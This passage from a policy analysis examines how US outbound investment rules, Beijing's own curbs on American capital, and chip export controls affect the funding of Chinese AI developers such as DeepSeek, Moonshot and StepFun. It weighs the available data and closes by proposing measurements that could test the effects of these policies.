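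*Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, it found that rounds with any foreign investor made up only 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak, between 2018 and 2021. The two databases define deals and investors differently. One possible reason for the gap is how they treat funds such as HongShan, which was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until it became independent.

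Other counts cover Chinese start-ups of every kind. Park's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter* reports the earliest fall, and S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) reports a later one. China Innovation Watch cites figures from the data company Dealroom. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives the share for all foreign investors.

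| What the source counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American venture money in Chinese start-ups | $17.4 billion in 2018 | Under $4 billion in 2019 | Park |
| Rounds that included American venture money | $8.26 billion in 2022 | $3.93 billion in 2023 | S&P Global |
| American share of start-up funding | Over 20% in 2017–18 | Under 2% in early 2025 | China Innovation Watch |
| Venture deals with any foreign investor, by value | 54.8% in 2018 | About 20% in 2023 | Wang |
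| AI deals with any foreign investor, by value | 9% to 10% in 2018–21 | 3.7% in 2023, 7.1% in 2025 | Tng and George |

The steepest drop came four years before President Biden signed the first investment order in August 2023. The order may still have led investors to leave sooner, before it took effect. Wang writes that many international firms split off their Chinese businesses or left in anticipation.

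But Chinese investors were pulling back too (Axios, *China's venture capital collapse*, 2024), and an American order cannot explain much of that. Wang blames Beijing's 2018 rules on wealth-management products, which had supplied much of the private money, and its 2021 crackdown on companies such as Alibaba. Nobody appears to have separated the effects of Beijing's policies from those of the American rules.

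In AI, the foreign share rose in 2025, the first year of the American limits. It jumped to 21.6% in the first months of 2026, but so few deals had closed that one or two large ones could account for the change. Investors from the Gulf or Singapore may have replaced some of the Americans, but the published figures do not show foreign investors' nationalities.

### How Chinese developers pay their bills

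DeepSeek refused outside money for years, then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round in June 2026. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in roughly 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

The terms of that round were unusual. Commercial investors agreed not to sell for five years and got no votes, while a state AI fund got votes and could sell at any time, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). An American venture fund on the commercial terms would have had little formal influence over the company, so Washington could withhold little of the role an investor usually plays.

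Moonshot closed a funding round in the autumn at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. StepFun, a smaller Shanghai developer, reportedly raised $717 million in January (Lazarus 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*). Zhipu and MiniMax had already gone public.

| Developer | Latest known funding | Listing |
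|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Second round of at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion), reported in October 2026 | Shanghai, possibly from spring 2027 |
| Moonshot | Round at a valuation of about $50 billion, reported in October 2026 | Hong Kong, planned for early 2027; up to $5 billion |
| Zhipu | $559 million from its listing | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 |
| MiniMax | $619 million from its listing | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 |
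| StepFun | $717 million, January 2026 | Hong Kong, under consideration; about $500 million |

The state supplies much of this money. Before 2018, government-linked investors joined fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year, and in 2025 they joined more than 140. Wang reports that state capital supplied 82% of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024. In January 2025 Beijing set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund, and within a year it added a 100 billion yuan fund for venture capital in several technologies.

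The large technology companies spend far more than the start-ups. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice what they spent in 2025, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

American investors can still buy Zhipu and MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange, because the American rules exempt listed securities. Such purchases seldom bring the company new money or advice. Moonshot's listing would give American investors the same access, while DeepSeek's would give them less, because mainland exchanges are harder for foreigners to use.

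Some American money may also reach Chinese AI firms through investment funds. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites business records that list IDG Capital, Boyu Capital and Monolith among the investors in DeepSeek's second round. American pension funds and university endowments have been major backers of China-focused venture funds, but the list does not show whose money these firms invested in DeepSeek.

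### Beijing closes the same door

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had told several private companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies* relayed the report, which listed Moonshot and StepFun among the companies. Officials had also told ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to let existing shareholders sell to Americans without clearance. No Chinese official confirmed the report at the time.

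The trigger for China's crackdown on American capital was Manus, an AI agent company backed by the American fund Benchmark. Its Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced it would buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials investigated whether the sale broke China's rules on foreign investment and technology exports, barred the two co-founders from leaving China and ordered the deal cancelled, according to Startmag's *Not just Manus, everything about China's crackdown on American capital*.

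Beijing has also moved against the offshore holding companies that Chinese start-ups use to raise dollars. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all registered in the Cayman Islands. After the Manus affair, China's securities regulator signalled that companies registered abroad might find it harder to get listings approved. StepFun began dissolving its foreign structure and Moonshot consulted lawyers about doing the same, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. The process takes six to twelve months and could make foreign money harder to raise.

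The American rules now add very little for Moonshot or StepFun, because a California venture fund would first need Beijing's permission to invest.

The American rules still have some effect, because Beijing's approval system lets it allow the deals it wants. If an American investor offered a Chinese lab rare expertise, Chinese officials would have good reason to approve the deal, and only the American rule would stop it. The reported instructions also went to particular companies, and thousands of smaller AI firms may never have received one.

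U.S. officials worry that an American director will teach a Chinese start-up how to grow, while Chinese officials worry that the director will learn the company's secrets. Both could be right. The Chinese concern lends some support to American opponents of a ban, who argue that investors bring information home.

### Money or chips

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. By 2026 he was raising billions, reportedly because he needed to stop rivals from hiring away his researchers. Share options are worth more to staff once outside investors have valued the company.

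Logan Wright of Rhodium told The New York Times that, in the long run, financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than the shortage of chips. His main evidence is that AI revenue falls far short of spending. Revenue from the 13 companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of what they plan to spend on infrastructure this year. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are now spending more cash than they take in.

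American labs can also raise more money than Chinese labs. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its share offering in November 2026, according to UDN's summary of the Times report, *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*. DeepSeek's two funding rounds total about $19 billion.

Even if Wright is right, American investment rules may not cause much of the shortage. Chinese AI firms received $13.9 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). If American investors had supplied a fifth of that, their share of all Chinese start-up funding in 2017–18, they would have put in about $2.8 billion, or 2% of the $139 billion that the 13 large companies plan to spend this year. Liang alone put slightly more than $2.8 billion into DeepSeek.

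Chinese investors put $17.2 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, more than Chinese AI companies raised from all investors, so in principle they could have funded every Chinese AI deal themselves.

The evidence suggests that chip controls have a larger effect. From 2022 to mid-2026, American companies accumulated computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Chinese companies about 2.6 million, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by UDN. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from six times China's total to twelve times. No comparable estimate for investment limits is known.

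Recent reports from the labs are consistent with this. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips after Washington tightened the rules on renting them abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of limited access to chips and partly because American labs have made distillation harder, but does not mention a shortage of American investors.

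The effects of limiting money and limiting chips are also hard to separate, because chip scarcity raises prices. Sellers on a Chinese second-hand site have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price. At that rate, the hypothetical $2.8 billion would buy what $350 million buys in California. Chip controls reduce what a Chinese lab can buy with its money, so their effect can look like a financing problem in its accounts.

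The case for capital restrictions is stronger for young companies. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, writes that state-driven funds tend to favour later-stage companies, though Yap runs the Asian business of a lender that could gain if founders sought new sources of finance. Wang, however, describes the newest state funds as aimed at young companies.

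Backing from a well-known American investor can also attract other investors. Luong (2024), in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, gave Congress's US-China commission the example of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. After Intel's venture arm invested, the company's profile rose and a state-backed fund from Zhuhai invested too. The fund might not have done so without Intel's investment.

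Science Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* argues more broadly that the loss of foreign investors and their advice helps explain why China now produces fewer new technology giants. By 2024 China was creating companies worth $1 billion at only 40% of the American rate. Beijing's own restrictions began pushing foreigners out around 2020, so American policy can be only partly responsible. If the effect is real, it will appear over many years as companies fail to grow.

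### Whether restrictions spur self-reliance

Opponents of restrictions often argue that they push China to build its own substitutes, and the timing sometimes fits. Beijing created its 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened chip controls and weeks after the investment rules took effect. But because the two American measures came so close together, the timing does not establish which one mattered, if either did. Beijing had also made AI a strategic priority in 2017 and was financing its own chipmakers years before the investment rules.

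Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, offer the most systematic evidence. They studied forks, which are copies of public software projects that developers make to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that need less computing power after the 2022 chip controls.

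The study is about chips, not capital, and it shows only a correlation. Chinese developers might have moved to open models at about that time anyway, because their government had promoted open collaboration since 2015 and good Chinese models were appearing. Forking a project takes almost no effort, so a rise in forks is weak evidence that China became better at building AI.

A country cut off from chips has to learn to make them, but one cut off from foreign investment can replace it with money it already has, though the replacement may be worse. Luong told the commission that China's state investment funds suffer from corruption, waste and poor coordination, and that some regions set up AI funds with few local AI companies to invest in. According to Money.bg's *Китай ще блокира американския капитал за своите AI пионери*, strict conditions leave about half the money in such funds unspent.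 On this evidence, less American capital probably made Chinese AI more dependent on the state, but not necessarily stronger.

### What the restrictions cost

American investors lose the gains they might have made. Moonshot was worth $10 billion in January 2026 and about $50 billion in October. A fund that bought $10 million of its shares in January would now have a stake worth almost five times as much on paper, before dilution from later rounds.

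Those prices may not last. Wang compares the Chinese AI market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until the drum stops and someone is left holding it. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years. If prices fall, a ban could spare some American pension funds losses.

Funds that have already invested in Chinese companies can have trouble selling their stakes. ByteDance has no public listing, so early backers and employees sell to other investors when they want cash, and Beijing's April instruction makes it harder for them to sell to Americans. According to Dünya's *Özel sermaye devleri Çin’de frene bastı*, the ten largest private equity firms completed no full exit from a mainland Chinese company in 2025 and made no new investment there in the first seven months of 2026. These firms invest in many kinds of businesses, and Dünya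 attributes their difficulties mainly to conditions in China.

American exchanges have lost Chinese listings. Four Chinese AI and chip companies raised $2.4 billion in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026. WeRide, a Chinese self-driving company, raised $120 million when it listed on Nasdaq in October 2024. Beijing's scrutiny of foreign listings and the threat of delisting under the American audit law explain more of this loss than the investment rules, which do not forbid a listing in New York.

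The US government would also learn less about Chinese AI firms, because the Treasury's proposed flat ban would end investors' reports on smaller AI deals. American venture capitalists still travel to China to meet founders, according to The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises*, but founders will tell a visitor less than they would tell a board member.

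The effects of retaliation are harder to estimate. News of Beijing's instructions came within two days of a White House announcement on distillation, and The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* presented the two as one escalation, though the Manus sale seems to have prompted the instructions more directly. In December, Rhodium predicted that fear of Chinese retaliation would help keep Washington from committing fully to strict technology controls. If investment limits use up some of Washington's willingness to confront Beijing, it could end up giving up chip controls that matter more.

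### An aim that does not depend on slowing anyone

Advocates can accept most of this and still want the restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposed rule would stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The rule could do that even if Chinese developers immediately replaced all the lost money from other sources. Advocates can argue that the US is right to refuse to fund an adversary's critical technologies even if others will.

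No figure about the speed of Chinese AI can refute that argument, though it sits badly with the exemption for listed shares.

The case for denying Chinese companies prestige rests partly on the assumption that a foreign investor's name helps them, and the evidence for this varies by company. Easy Tech seems to have gained from Intel's name. DeepSeek sought about 50 billion yuan in its second round and attracted at least 80 billion, with Tencent and CATL as the main backers.

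### What to measure

The Treasury could publish yearly totals from the reports it already receives, giving the American part of each round separately. That would fix the flaw in CSET's count, but the totals would miss the smallest deals, which investors don't have to report.

Researchers could also compare similar Chinese start-ups on either side of the current rule's thresholds. American limits apply to a company that trained a model with slightly more computation than the reporting level, but not to one that used slightly less. If the companies above that level raised less money, hired fewer people or released models later, the rules would probably be the reason. This would test the reporting duty better than the ban, because very few companies train models near the higher threshold. The proposed flat ban would remove both thresholds, so researchers should begin collecting data before the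 final rule, due by March 2027.

Beijing's decisions on American investors' applications would also help show how much the American rules matter. If it rejected nearly all of them, the rules would be largely redundant for the companies it controls most closely, but if it approved many, the rules would be blocking investment that Beijing would allow.

Moonshot's listing is a simpler test of whether money or chips matter more. If the company raises $5 billion and its computing power grows to match, a lack of money was holding it back. If it leaves the cash in the bank, or buys servers at several times the American price, the constraint was the supply of chips.
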